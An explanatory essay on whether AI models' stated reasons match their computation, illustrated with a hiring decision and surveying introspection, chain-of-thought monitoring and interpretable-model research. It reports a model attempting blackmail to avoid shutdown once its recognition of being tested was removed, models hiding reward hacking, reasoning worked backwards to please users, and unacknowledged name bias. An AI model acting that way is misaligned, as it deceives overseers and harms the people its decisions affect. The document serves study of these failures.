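The argument from sequential depth does not apply to "more relevant experience", because the model gave that reason after it had made its choice. But the attention step can draw on activations from when the network processed the résumés, so the model has more information available than the text alone.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model uses its earlier internal activations when it explains its own output. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's answer as though the model had written it, then asked whether the word was intentional. In one example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 called it an accident. When he also planted the pattern for "bread" in the activations from before that word, the model called it intentional. Its explanation therefore depended on earlier activations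 as well as on the visible text. But the planted pattern also led it to claim that it had intended a word it hadn't written.

Anthropic found a similar dependence with the Jacobian lens. Researchers asked Claude to think of a sport silently and then name it. When they replaced the internal pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", Claude said it had been thinking of rugby. But Claude was less able to report patterns outside the small set that the lens reads. If a preference for certain names works through those other patterns, the model could report everything it has access to and still leave out the reason for its choice.

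### Planting a thought and asking about it

In his main experiment, Lindsey knew independently what state the model should report, which researchers usually don't. To get a pattern for a word, he recorded the model's activations on "Tell me about" followed by that word, and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its activations, added the pattern, and asked whether it detected a thought and what it was about. He counted a trial as a success only if the model answered coherently, reported the injection before naming the concept, and named the right concept. The order matters because a model that had already written the word could detect the injection by reading its own output.

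Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models claimed to detect one. Lindsey also checked whether the added patterns just make a model say "yes", and found that they did not increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions. The model may also have claimed a detection only to get a chance to talk about the word, so he invited it to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. It still succeeded 18% of the time.

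These rates make a positive report far more informative than a negative one. Suppose researchers inject a thought in half of 200 trials. At a 20% success rate with no false alarms, the model correctly reports 20 of the 100 injections and misses 80. Of the 180 trials without a correct report, 80 (44%) would still contain an injection, compared with 50% of all trials. An employer should be similarly cautious about a model's denial that an applicant's name influenced it.

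In one failed trial, the model denied detecting an injection of "ocean" but added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". Very strong injections made it ramble about the concept or produce garbled text. When Lindsey did not explain the set-up and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection. Models that had only been pretrained reported an injection no more often when there was one than when there was none, so the ability seems to depend on how developers train a model after pretraining.

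Lindsey stresses that models usually fail, that injected activations are unlike anything that occurs in ordinary use, and that the mechanism may be shallow and specialised. He also warns that even when a model names the right concept, it may invent the details it adds about how the injected thought feels.

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found a related ability in an open model from the Qwen family. The researchers injected concepts into an earlier part of the conversation and later asked the model about them. The model reported 0.3% of the injections, but 39.9% after reading a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. Even when the model denied an injection, the logit lens showed clear signs of detection in its activations, though these signs faded in the final layers. A model's denial therefore doesn't show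 that the information is missing from the network.

Detecting an injection is easier than identifying the injected concept. With nine equally likely concepts, perfect identification would convey log₂ 9, or about 3.17, bits of information. The Qwen model's answers conveyed 1.05 bits with the helpful document and 0.61 bits without it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses Lindsey's task and scores detection and identification separately. The title of *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) suggests a more sceptical interpretation, that a model can detect a change in its activations without identifying what the change is about.

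Some of Lindsey's results fit that interpretation. Random patterns with no known meaning led Opus 4.1 to report a thought in 9 of 100 trials, and the words it offered showed no discernible pattern. But he counted a trial as successful only if the model identified the right concept, so chance or a general sense of disturbance can't easily explain the successes. This matters in hiring because a model that could report only that something had influenced it would not help the applicant find out whether that was his name.

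### Training explanations to predict behaviour

If models are unreliable witnesses, training might improve them. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train models for self-consistency, which includes agreement between what a model says about its behaviour and what it does. One version checks an explanation by changing the factor that it calls decisive and running the model again. The score, φ, is 0 if the new choice fits the explanation and −1 if it doesn't. Training then tries to increase

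usual training objective + λ × average φ

The constant λ sets how much weight consistency gets. Ordinary ratings only require an explanation to be convincing, but this method also requires it to pass a test. Pres and colleagues also discuss training a model to predict what happens when researchers change its activations, which would tie its explanations more closely to its computation.

In one experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model only on what it would say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect, never on its behaviour in the task itself. The model then behaved dishonestly less often in Anthropic's tests. This suggests that training a model to describe itself can change how it behaves, but it doesn't show that the descriptions were accurate.

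A model's explanation can also be consistent with a test result without giving the full reason for the decision. In the invented sum used earlier, the second applicant's name counted for more than her experience, but she needed both to win. If the model's explanation is that her experience decided the matter, and the test removes only her experience, she loses as the explanation implies, and φ is 0 even though the explanation left out her name. A test that removes only her name would expose the omission, but someone has to think of including that test.

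Vague answers can also score well, since "overall fit" is compatible with almost any choice. Pres and colleagues worry that models could similarly avoid contradictions by becoming too cautious to be useful, and they suggest also training for helpfulness and specificity. Even an explanation that predicts every choice might describe the wrong route, as with the two ways of computing XOR.

Pres and colleagues concede that consistency alone does not guarantee transparency or honesty. If human raters judge whether an explanation fits, they may approve it because it is worded persuasively. Pres and colleagues reply that deception becomes harder to sustain as the range of tests grows, and that a model trained to explain itself might report a deceptive intention. This reply is plausible for the factors the tests cover, but for other factors it assumes that accuracy on the tested ones carries over.

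Developers could also train the behaviour to match the explanation, which might be the better remedy for the first applicant. A model that claims to judge by experience would then have to do so, at least in the situations that training covered.

### How the conditions can erode

The case for relying on chain of thought assumes that the model still needs text for long reasoning and that the text still means what it appears to mean. Training can weaken the second assumption. If developers reward only correct final answers, the written reasoning doesn't have to be readable, and Korbak and colleagues warn that it may drift away from ordinary English as developers do more of this training. If developers reward written reasoning for being short or inoffensive, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing how it decides.

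Training on polished answers can also affect the chain of thought indirectly, because the same weights produce both. If developers use the chain of thought to find cheating and then change the training tasks to prevent it, several training runs could favour forms of cheating that leave no trace in the text. Korbak and colleagues think some direct training of the reasoning could still be worthwhile if it made models much safer, so they don't recommend preserving today's chains of thought in every case.

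New architectures may remove a model's need to reason in text. A latent-reasoning model feeds its activations back into the network instead of a written token. If Gemma 3 27B did this for 1,000 steps, it could perform 11.7 million sequential operations without producing a readable word. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) looked at open models with an ordinary chain of thought and found none with a depth above 17,000 on their version of the measure. A looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before it writes a token, falls between these two kinds of model, depending on the number of loops.

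For some designs, the calculated depth depends on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, revises a whole block of text over up to 48 rounds, usually 12 to 16. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that the model's depth is only 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if people can understand what passes between rounds. If they can't, the depth grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds.

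Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI acknowledged its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor and called the decline serious. OpenAI also said the model still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning that complex tasks require. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head". According to Fortune (2026), safety researchers were alarmed by press reports that Astra uses a looped design, and OpenAI staff called the alarm unwarranted.

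Sheffield and colleagues, writing in November, say the cause of the decline is still unclear. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues point out that Astra's computation could still be two or three times as deep as that of the models just before it, if those were somewhat shallower than GPT-4. They consider even a doubling significant, since it would equal years of growth in ordinary models.

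Their measure, depth, would not change if a model's written reasoning turned to gibberish during training, so they also want companies to test directly whether people can understand the text. But a developer can calculate depth from the planned design before training starts, while it can still choose a different design.

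## The view that results can be tested instead, or readable models used

People trust a kitchen scale without knowing how it works because they can check it with a one-kilogram bag of sugar. Some philosophers argue similarly that if an AI system's results hold up in tests, nobody needs to know how it reached them. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and others think, by contrast, that when a decision matters a great deal, people should not use a system whose route to it is hidden. Neither proposal involves taking a trained network apart to find its reasons.

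### Trust based on results

Medicine offers a precedent for relying on tests. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London points out that doctors often use treatments before anyone knows how they work. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane did not work out how it relieves pain until 1971. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, and researchers still disagree about why it works. Evidence that patients improved was enough to justify both drugs.

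London thinks demonstrated accuracy should often count for more than an explanation, and the history of heart medicine supports him. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats can lead to sudden death. The reasoning was convincing, and the drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats. But when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of the drugs with a placebo, patients who took the drugs died at a higher rate than those who took the placebo.

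Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed this view into a general theory called computational reliabilism in 2018, and Durán and Karin Jongsma applied it to medical AI in 2021. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* quotes the central claim of the 2021 paper, that researchers may believe an AI system's results if the algorithm yields "most of the time, trustworthy results". On this view, they don't need to know how the algorithm works inside. Scientists already treat instruments this way, and many people who use a microscope well could not explain its optics.

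The black hole paper defends this view for a difficult case. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio dishes around the world, but it has so few that many very different images fit the same data. Astronomers need software to choose among the images, and they are falling behind. In 2024 they published an image from observations made in 2018. Machine learning could speed up the work, and the paper argues that astronomers could trust it without examining the network's internal workings, provided that other methods independently check its images. The paper also identifies a problem outside the network. Some of the proposed systems would learn from simulations of hot plasma around the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, and astronomers do not fully understand how those simulations succeed or fail.

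An employer has no comparable check on the warehouse decision. She will see how the second applicant performs, but not how the first would have. She could ask an experienced recruiter to judge the same résumés, but the model was trained on text about recruiters' choices, so the recruiter's judgment may match the model's output because both reflect the same bias.

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues argue that critics hold machines to a standard that people do not meet. Nobody can inspect the neural process behind a judge's or a recruiter's decision. We accept their stated reasons, even though psychologists have found that people sometimes invent reasons for their own choices. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that a machine should give reasons for its decisions, as we expect people to, but should not have to reveal its mechanism.

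This is a fair reply to anyone who would trust a recruiter's word but demand a complete account of a model's internal workings. It doesn't settle how much evidence an applicant should get in either case. A biased recruiter affects the people who apply to her company, while a popular model can repeat the same bias at thousands of companies. But a model is easier to test than a recruiter. An employer can submit the same two résumés a hundred times with the names swapped, and if each test starts a new conversation, the model retains nothing from the earlier ones.

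Wood and Rebera argue that people with good judgement and some knowledge of a system can use it responsibly without fully understanding it. They describe security staff using an opaque system that flags threats on video. If it flags an unarmed person, someone who watches the footage can see the mistake and decide not to act. The same mistake inside an autonomous weapon could kill the person before anyone intervenes. They also treat judgement as a limited resource and acknowledge that a human supervisor may defer too readily to the machine.

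Their remedy works best when an error is visible in the individual case, as it is when the footage shows empty hands. A slight preference for certain names usually isn't visible in a single hiring decision. If both applicants are qualified, a careful employer could read both résumés and find the recommendation reasonable.

### What 3,000 clean trials establish

Suppose testers give a model 3,000 independent tasks and it fails none of them. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean record is

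(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

If a model fails at a rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 independent trials is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.05. A model that failed at least that often would show a failure at least about 95% of the time. So 3,000 trials without a failure support, at 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 1 in 1,000. The "rule of three" is a shortcut for this calculation, giving an upper limit on the failure rate of roughly 3/n after n trials without a failure.

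If people use the model a million times a day, a rate just below that limit means nearly 1,000 failures a day. The true number could be much smaller, or zero, but the trials can't show that. To bring the limit down to 1 in a million, the testers would need about 3 million trials without a failure, and someone or something would have to judge every answer correctly.

The calculation also assumes that real use resembles the tests. In an invented example, a model unfairly rejects 5% of applicants who have a gap in their employment and treats everyone else correctly. If only 1% of the test résumés have a gap, the failure rate in the tests is 0.05%, and the model has a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If 20% of the résumés that employers submit have a gap, the failure rate in use is 1%, ten times the limit that the failure-free tests seemed to support. At a million uses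 a day, the model would make 10,000 unfair rejections daily.

Testers of a single-purpose system can reduce this problem by drawing test cases from its real workload. Doing this once isn't enough for a general-purpose model, because its mix of tasks isn't fixed. Users bring new tasks, and an agent with access to email and files encounters situations that depend on its own earlier actions. Testers can sample last month's use, but people may use the model differently next month, especially after an update makes it better at something.

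Drug trials avoid some of these difficulties because they test a substance of known composition, at a stated dose, for a particular condition. London's comparison therefore supports trusting a model with a narrow, well-tested task, such as detecting one disease in one type of scan, more than it supports trusting a chatbot with whatever anyone types. Even for a narrow task, the tests have to include the cases that matter. The versions of BERT described earlier scored about equally well on the ordinary test but differed in how much they relied on gender.

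### When the model recognises the test

Drug trials usually conceal who is receiving the drug, because patients who know may report different results. A language model adds a further complication, since its behaviour can depend on signs that it is being tested. Testers may then learn how it behaves in tests but much less about how it behaves elsewhere.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, describes a test of whether its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 would resort to blackmail. The model played a company's email assistant. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and intended to shut the assistant down that day. Anthropic's researchers examined the model's activations with the Jacobian lens, which lists words that an activation tends to make the model say. Before the model had written anything, the lists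 included "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional".

To test whether these last two mattered, the researchers listed 28 words and word fragments associated with artificial situations, such as "scenario", "simulation" and "benchmark". They removed the corresponding patterns from the model's activations at every point in the text, in the layers where the lens gives meaningful results. They ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each, with and without the removal.

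| | Patterns intact | Patterns removed |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrote that the situation was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs (7%) |

The model's reasoning usually began by identifying the scenario as a test of its ethics when the patterns were intact, and it then declined to use blackmail. After the patterns were removed, it treated the shutdown as real, and in a minority of runs it concluded that blackmail was its only option. Anthropic called the result concerning because it suggests that the model's good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test.

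By the rule of three, the 180 clean runs support a blackmail rate below about 1 in 60. After the removal, the rate was about 1 in 14, which shows how misleading the original result could have been. The rule doesn't strictly apply to either figure, because 30 runs of one prompt are less informative than 30 independent situations.

The experiment doesn't show that Sonnet 4.5 would blackmail 7% of real executives. It used one extreme and contrived story, and removing 28 patterns put the model in a state that may never occur in ordinary use. The figures compare the edited model with the unedited one. Comparing it also with a model that had lost 28 unrelated patterns of similar strength would help show how much of the change came from losing the recognition of a test and how much from disturbing the network. The edited model still refused in the great majority of runs, often on the ground that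 blackmail is wrong. The researchers conclude that recognising the test was one cause of the good behaviour among others, which is about as much as the numbers can support.

The same paper contains broader evidence that a model's internal representations differ between tests and real use. For Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers calculated a score that rises when the lens favours "fictional" and "simulation" over a hundred unrelated words. Of sixteen sets of tests, twelve scored higher than Anthropic's internal sessions with its coding tool, and ten scored higher than internal chat conversations. The researchers rewrote the prompts in eleven sets to resemble real use, which lowered the average score for all eleven, and clearly so for eight. More realistic prompts therefore reduced the difference but did not remove it. The researchers acknowledge that the score is crude, since a model may well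 represent "fictional" during an ordinary conversation about novels.

This is a problem for the claim that testing makes it unnecessary to look inside. The blackmail test gave a perfect result, and the researchers learned how fragile it was by changing the model's activations. A model sometimes writes that it suspects a test, but if it recognised a test without writing so, an outside tester would have no sign of it. Results are still the only direct evidence of what a system does, and reading the network cannot replace them. But for a general-purpose model, even a long record of good test results has to come with some reason to think that the model would behave the same way after testing ends.

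### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models whose rules a person can read, instead of trusting black boxes or trying to explain them. She mainly criticizes methods that explain one model with a second, simpler one. If the second model always matched what the first computes, she argues, nobody would need the first. If it matches only 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and a user who can't tell which ones has little reason to trust any of them.

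The argument remains popular, but an explanation of one decision can be correct without reproducing the whole model. If exchanging the applicants' names reliably reverses the choice, the names influenced it, whatever else the network computed. *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable* (Guillaud, 2026) reports a recent restatement by the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, who goes too far in saying that explaining a black box is impossible by definition. Rudin's argument is strongest against a general account that claims to cover every case. The network that learned modular addition illustrates her point, because once researchers had a full account of its method, anyone could use the formula instead of the network.

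Rudin also warns that an explanation can match a model's predictions and still give the wrong reasons. Her example is COMPAS, the program American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS's scores that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can approximate a program that doesn't. Rudin says only that ProPublica's model could not establish that COMPAS was using race; she doesn't claim to know that COMPAS ignores it.

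COMPAS requires more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin compares it with a list of rules that a learning algorithm, CORELS, found in data from Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
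- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The two had similar rates of correct and incorrect predictions on the Florida data. The list is short because CORELS minimises

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

When λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule reduces error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list can be very hard computationally, but it took less than a minute on this data.

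A short list also leads to fewer clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of the entries, a form with 130 entries contains at least one mistake about 73% of the time, while a form with only age, sex and prior offences contains one about 3% of the time. A readable rule can still be a bad one, but a defendant can see it and dispute it, as well as the entries. This list, for example, treats young men more harshly than young women, which a reader sees at once and may well consider unfair.

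The comparison is weaker evidence against neural networks than it may seem, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and only secrecy makes it a black box. Rudin's broader claim rests on her experience with tables of meaningful variables, where complicated and simple methods often perform about equally well. In her work predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' accuracy differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Readable results helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved accuracy much more. Rudin wrote that she had not yet found a high-stakes decision that needed a complete black box.

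For the warehouse job, the employer could follow her advice by writing a scoring sheet that gives two points for three years of warehouse work, two for having managed staff, and one for a forklift licence. This would define "relevant experience" before anyone saw a name. Someone would still have to fill in the sheet from each résumé, and if a language model did that, part of the black box would return. But a person could check an entry such as "managed staff: yes" against the résumé, while nobody can check an overall preference that way. The sheet would also leave out any strength the employer had not thought of, which is one reason employers like to use a model that can read anything.

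Rudin suggests forbidding black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. A milder version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. Kayser-Bril also favours a legal requirement, and thinks the obstacle is commercial, because nobody will pay for a model made of a few conditions they can apply in their head. Either rule could help with loans or bail, but would have less effect on chatbots, because no readable system is equally capable.

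### Attempts at a readable language model

Several groups are trying to build readable models. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) surveys the designs and proposes a useful test for them. The readable parts must lie on the path that produces the output, so that changing them changes the answer. Otherwise they only describe the network. Older designs of this kind were too limited for complex language tasks. Some newer ones regain ability by letting information bypass the readable parts through a side channel, but their explanations then match the computation less closely.

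OpenAI researchers tried to make a network's connections readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and set most of the weights to zero after each training step, keeping only the largest in each table. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was left, so each neuron had few connections for a researcher to trace.

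They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close quoted text. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models of similar ability. The model could still do the task when the researchers froze everything outside the circuit at its average activation, but it did much worse when they removed only the circuit.

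The quotation-mark circuit uses nine connections, few enough to describe completely. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the quoted text, an attention step uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal, which determines the closing mark.

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the signal over all the preceding text. The researchers realised that this method should fail on long lists. If each opening bracket counts as 1 and everything else as 0, two brackets in 10 tokens average 0.2, but two in 100 tokens average only 0.02, which may be too weak to register. The model did fail on long nested lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting an unknown failure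 is much better evidence for an interpretation of a circuit than a plausible description of cases the researchers had already seen.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. The researchers say the method cannot produce readable versions of the most capable models, although it may help them study narrow behaviour in those models. They chose three circuits because they looked simple, and interpreting each one took about a day of a researcher's work. The more complex circuits still contained neurons with several roles.

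Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) later studied how much of such a model people can understand without choosing a task first. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, they set single weights to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight matters, such as "near verbs of speaking". The researchers tested each rule on new text by restoring the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it did not. To pass, a rule could apply to no more than half of the text. Restoring the weight where the rule applied had to reverse at least 75% of the increase in loss caused by removing it, and restoring it elsewhere could reverse no more than 25%. For example, if removing a weight raised the loss by 0.010, reductions of 0.008 where the rule applied and 0.001 elsewhere would meet both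 thresholds.

The OpenAI model did best, with about 15% of its remaining weights passing reliably on new text. A second sparse model reached 9.6%, and two ordinary models reached 1.5% and 0.4%. Sparse training clearly helps, but even in the best model, most of the remaining weights had no short rule that passed. The test also covers only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to a decision.

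The company Guide Labs has built a much larger model on a different principle. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a language model with 8 billion weights that, according to the company, can trace any token it writes to parts of the prompt, to concepts people understand, and to training data. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explain the design. An ordinary transformer processes the text, but its result has to pass through a layer with more than 33,000 named concepts before the model chooses a word. The score for each possible word is then an exact sum:

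score = contributions of the named concepts + contribution of everything else

Training pushes the model to match its named concepts to labels that another program has attached to the training text, and to keep whatever the names don't cover separate. The company reports that the model's average benchmark results are within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. It also reports that the performance lost to readability does not grow with model size, and that the named concepts account for more of the prediction in larger models. These are the company's own measurements. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) compares several designs of this kind, including Steerling's, but its models have only about 4 to 10 million parameters, so it can't show whether the results hold at full size.

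The exact sum improves on an explanation written afterwards, because the named concepts do contribute to the score. But suppose, with invented numbers, that the named concepts favour the second applicant by 0.3 and everything else favours her by 0.6. The named concepts then account for only a third of the preference. The transformer that sets how strongly each concept is activated is also as hard to read as any other. If an applicant's name helped to activate "work experience", its effect would appear in the sum as part of the contribution from experience.

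A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look readable even if those concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The additive design partly answers this, since removing an active concept changes the sum. The concern that the labels may be inaccurate is harder to dismiss. Training rewards the model for activating "work experience" where the labelling program would apply that label, but agreement on the training text doesn't guarantee that the label will fit an unusual résumé.

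### What EU law asks of an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people affected by a significant decision made solely by automated means a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. Rudin observed that it was unclear whether such an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. European law does not require employers to use readable models.

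In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union held on 27 February 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough, but sending her a complicated formula would not, because she could not be expected to understand it. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, a court or regulator must see the information and weigh the company's interest against the customer's.

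Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right that also covers decisions in which a person takes part. People seriously affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk uses include recruitment. The article was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and, for some products, August 2028. Article 86 is separate from those duties but depends on the same classification, so job applicants may not be able to rely on it before December 2027.

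Neither law requires anyone to trace a decision through a network's activations. An employer could partly meet the court's standard by changing the first applicant's name or work history, running the comparison again, and telling him whether the model's choice changed.

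## Do a system's explanations match what it computed?

The model's explanation, "more relevant experience", may have been accurate, but its training did little to make it so. Raters and reward models judge only the finished text, so they can't check whether her experience led to the choice.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) describes other ways a model's stated reason can differ from the cause of its decision. The model writes both the choice and the explanation by predicting words, and that process has no separate information about how the earlier words were produced. Developers also tune models to sound coherent and helpful, and models tend to agree with their users. An employer who mentions that she values experience will probably get an explanation about experience. Asking for a reason can also change the decision, because models sometimes answer less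 accurately when the prompt requests an explanation. "Whom should I interview, and why?" may therefore produce a different name from "Whom should I interview?"

The conclusion that models have no access to the processes behind their answers is too strong. In Lindsey's experiments, Claude sometimes named a concept that he had planted in its activations. But it succeeded only about a fifth of the time at best, which is a poor basis for trusting an ordinary explanation.

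A mismatch between a system's explanation and its computation is most harmful when the system's decision is bad. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite experiments in which people found a model's explanation of a wrong answer persuasive, an effect known as adversarial helpfulness.

### Planting a cause in the prompt

Researchers usually can't see what caused an answer, so they introduce a cause themselves. They ask a question with and without an extra cue. If the cue reliably shifts answers toward the one it suggests, it is a cause of the change, and the researchers can check whether the explanations mention it.

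Miles Turpin and colleagues ran the best-known early test of this question in 2023, on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0. In one condition, the prompt began with worked examples whose correct option was always (A). In another, the user said which answer they thought was right. Averaged over 13 reasoning tasks, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points when the cue pointed to a wrong answer. The researchers read 426 explanations for answers that followed a cue, and only one explanation mentioned the cue.

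The explanations changed to suit the new answers. One question was whether it is plausible that the footballer Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen". Without a cue, the model wrote that players do shoot from outside the 18-yard box. With a cue favouring the opposite answer, it wrote that the phrase was uncommon in football and answered that the sentence was implausible. The second explanation gave no sign that the order of some earlier options had influenced the answer.

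Those models are long out of date, and neither was trained to work through problems at length, as later models are. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models that had this training. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, including a user's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and a message suggesting that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When the models switched to the hinted option, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%, averaged over the kinds of hint.

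*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (Šekrst, 2026) puts the disclosure rate in that experiment at well under 20%. That is true of many individual combinations of model and hint, but not of the two averages. Šekrst also recounts that when the researchers trained models on whether their final answers were correct, disclosure improved early on and then levelled off. Models that learned to exploit a flaw in their training task generally did not disclose this in writing, even though nobody had penalised them for disclosing it.

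Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that experiments of this type can measure faithfulness. The same model may answer the same prompt differently on two occasions, and removing a comma can change its answer. This is a good reason to distrust any single changed answer, but it doesn't explain the overall results, because random sensitivity would scatter answers across the options, and the cues drew them towards one. Their worry that altered prompts are unnatural is harder to rebut, since few employers paste in a file that contains the correct choice.

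Du and colleagues recently tested how a cue affects a model's reasoning. They gave a small reasoning model, Qwen3-1.7B, 100 personal stories whose readers had largely agreed that the author was in the wrong. A cue suggesting that the author was not in the wrong raised the share of answers siding with the author from 37% to 95%. The researchers then applied the same step-by-step restarts as in their mathematics experiment. The share of responses with at least one step that shifted the odds by more than ten percentage points fell from 58% without the cue to 15% with it.

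In most of the cued responses, then, the answer was nearly settled before the reasoning began, and the reasoning steps made little difference to it. This could be true even of a step that openly mentioned the cue. A response with such a step would pass the disclosure test, although the reasoning around it had not led to the answer.

### Adding 36 and 59

In the 2025 research that introduced attribution graphs, Anthropic compared a model's explanation with a reading of its internals. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. The graph showed two sets of features working in parallel. One set estimated the sum as "near 92". The other used only the last digits to determine that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

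When asked how it got the answer, Claude wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The network did combine the 6 with the 9, but the graph showed no carrying, and the explanation left out the estimate.

The model learned to add because correct digits lowered the loss during training, but it learned to describe addition from texts in which people explain the method they were taught at school. Nothing in training required its descriptions to draw on the method it used. Similarly, a model could learn from thousands of recruiters' emails how people justify a hiring choice, and learn from other patterns which applicant to choose.

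The graph is incomplete, so there could still be a carrying step somewhere in the part marked as error. The evidence for the last-digit path is stronger. The same features were active when the model predicted the year in a journal citation, which required adding a volume number to the journal's founding year. When the researchers replaced the features for 6 + 9 with those for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as the proposed mechanism implies.

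In a more troubling case from the same research, Claude was asked to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, though it can't work out that cosine without a calculator. When the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4, the model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The graph showed that it had worked backwards, dividing the suggested 4 by 5 to get the cosine it needed. When the researchers changed the user's suggestion, the written reasoning arrived at the new number. On an easier problem, finding the square root of 0.64, the model did calculate the root and kept to it whatever the user suggested.

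These examples show that an orderly written derivation can come from a computation that ran in the opposite direction. They can't be used to estimate how often a model reasons backwards, because the researchers chose them with a good idea of what they would find.

### Names on a résumé

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* tested the effect of an applicant's name, a more ordinary cue than a hidden answer. Models received real résumés under names that signalled different races and genders, and were asked whether to interview each person. Every prompt told them not to discriminate. In a bare version of the task, the instruction seemed to work and the models showed almost no bias.

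The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. When the details were Meta's, gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points appeared between the rates at which GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash selected Black and white candidates for interview. Asking the models to reason in writing first removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. Across all the conditions, the largest gaps reached 12 points. Every bias that appeared favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

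The researchers searched the written justifications for words about race or gender and also had GPT-4o review them. Neither method found any mention. They then used Claude 4 Sonnet in its reasoning mode, in a setting where it selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Changing the demographic signal reversed the decision on 63 résumés, and the written reasoning for these never acknowledged race or gender either.

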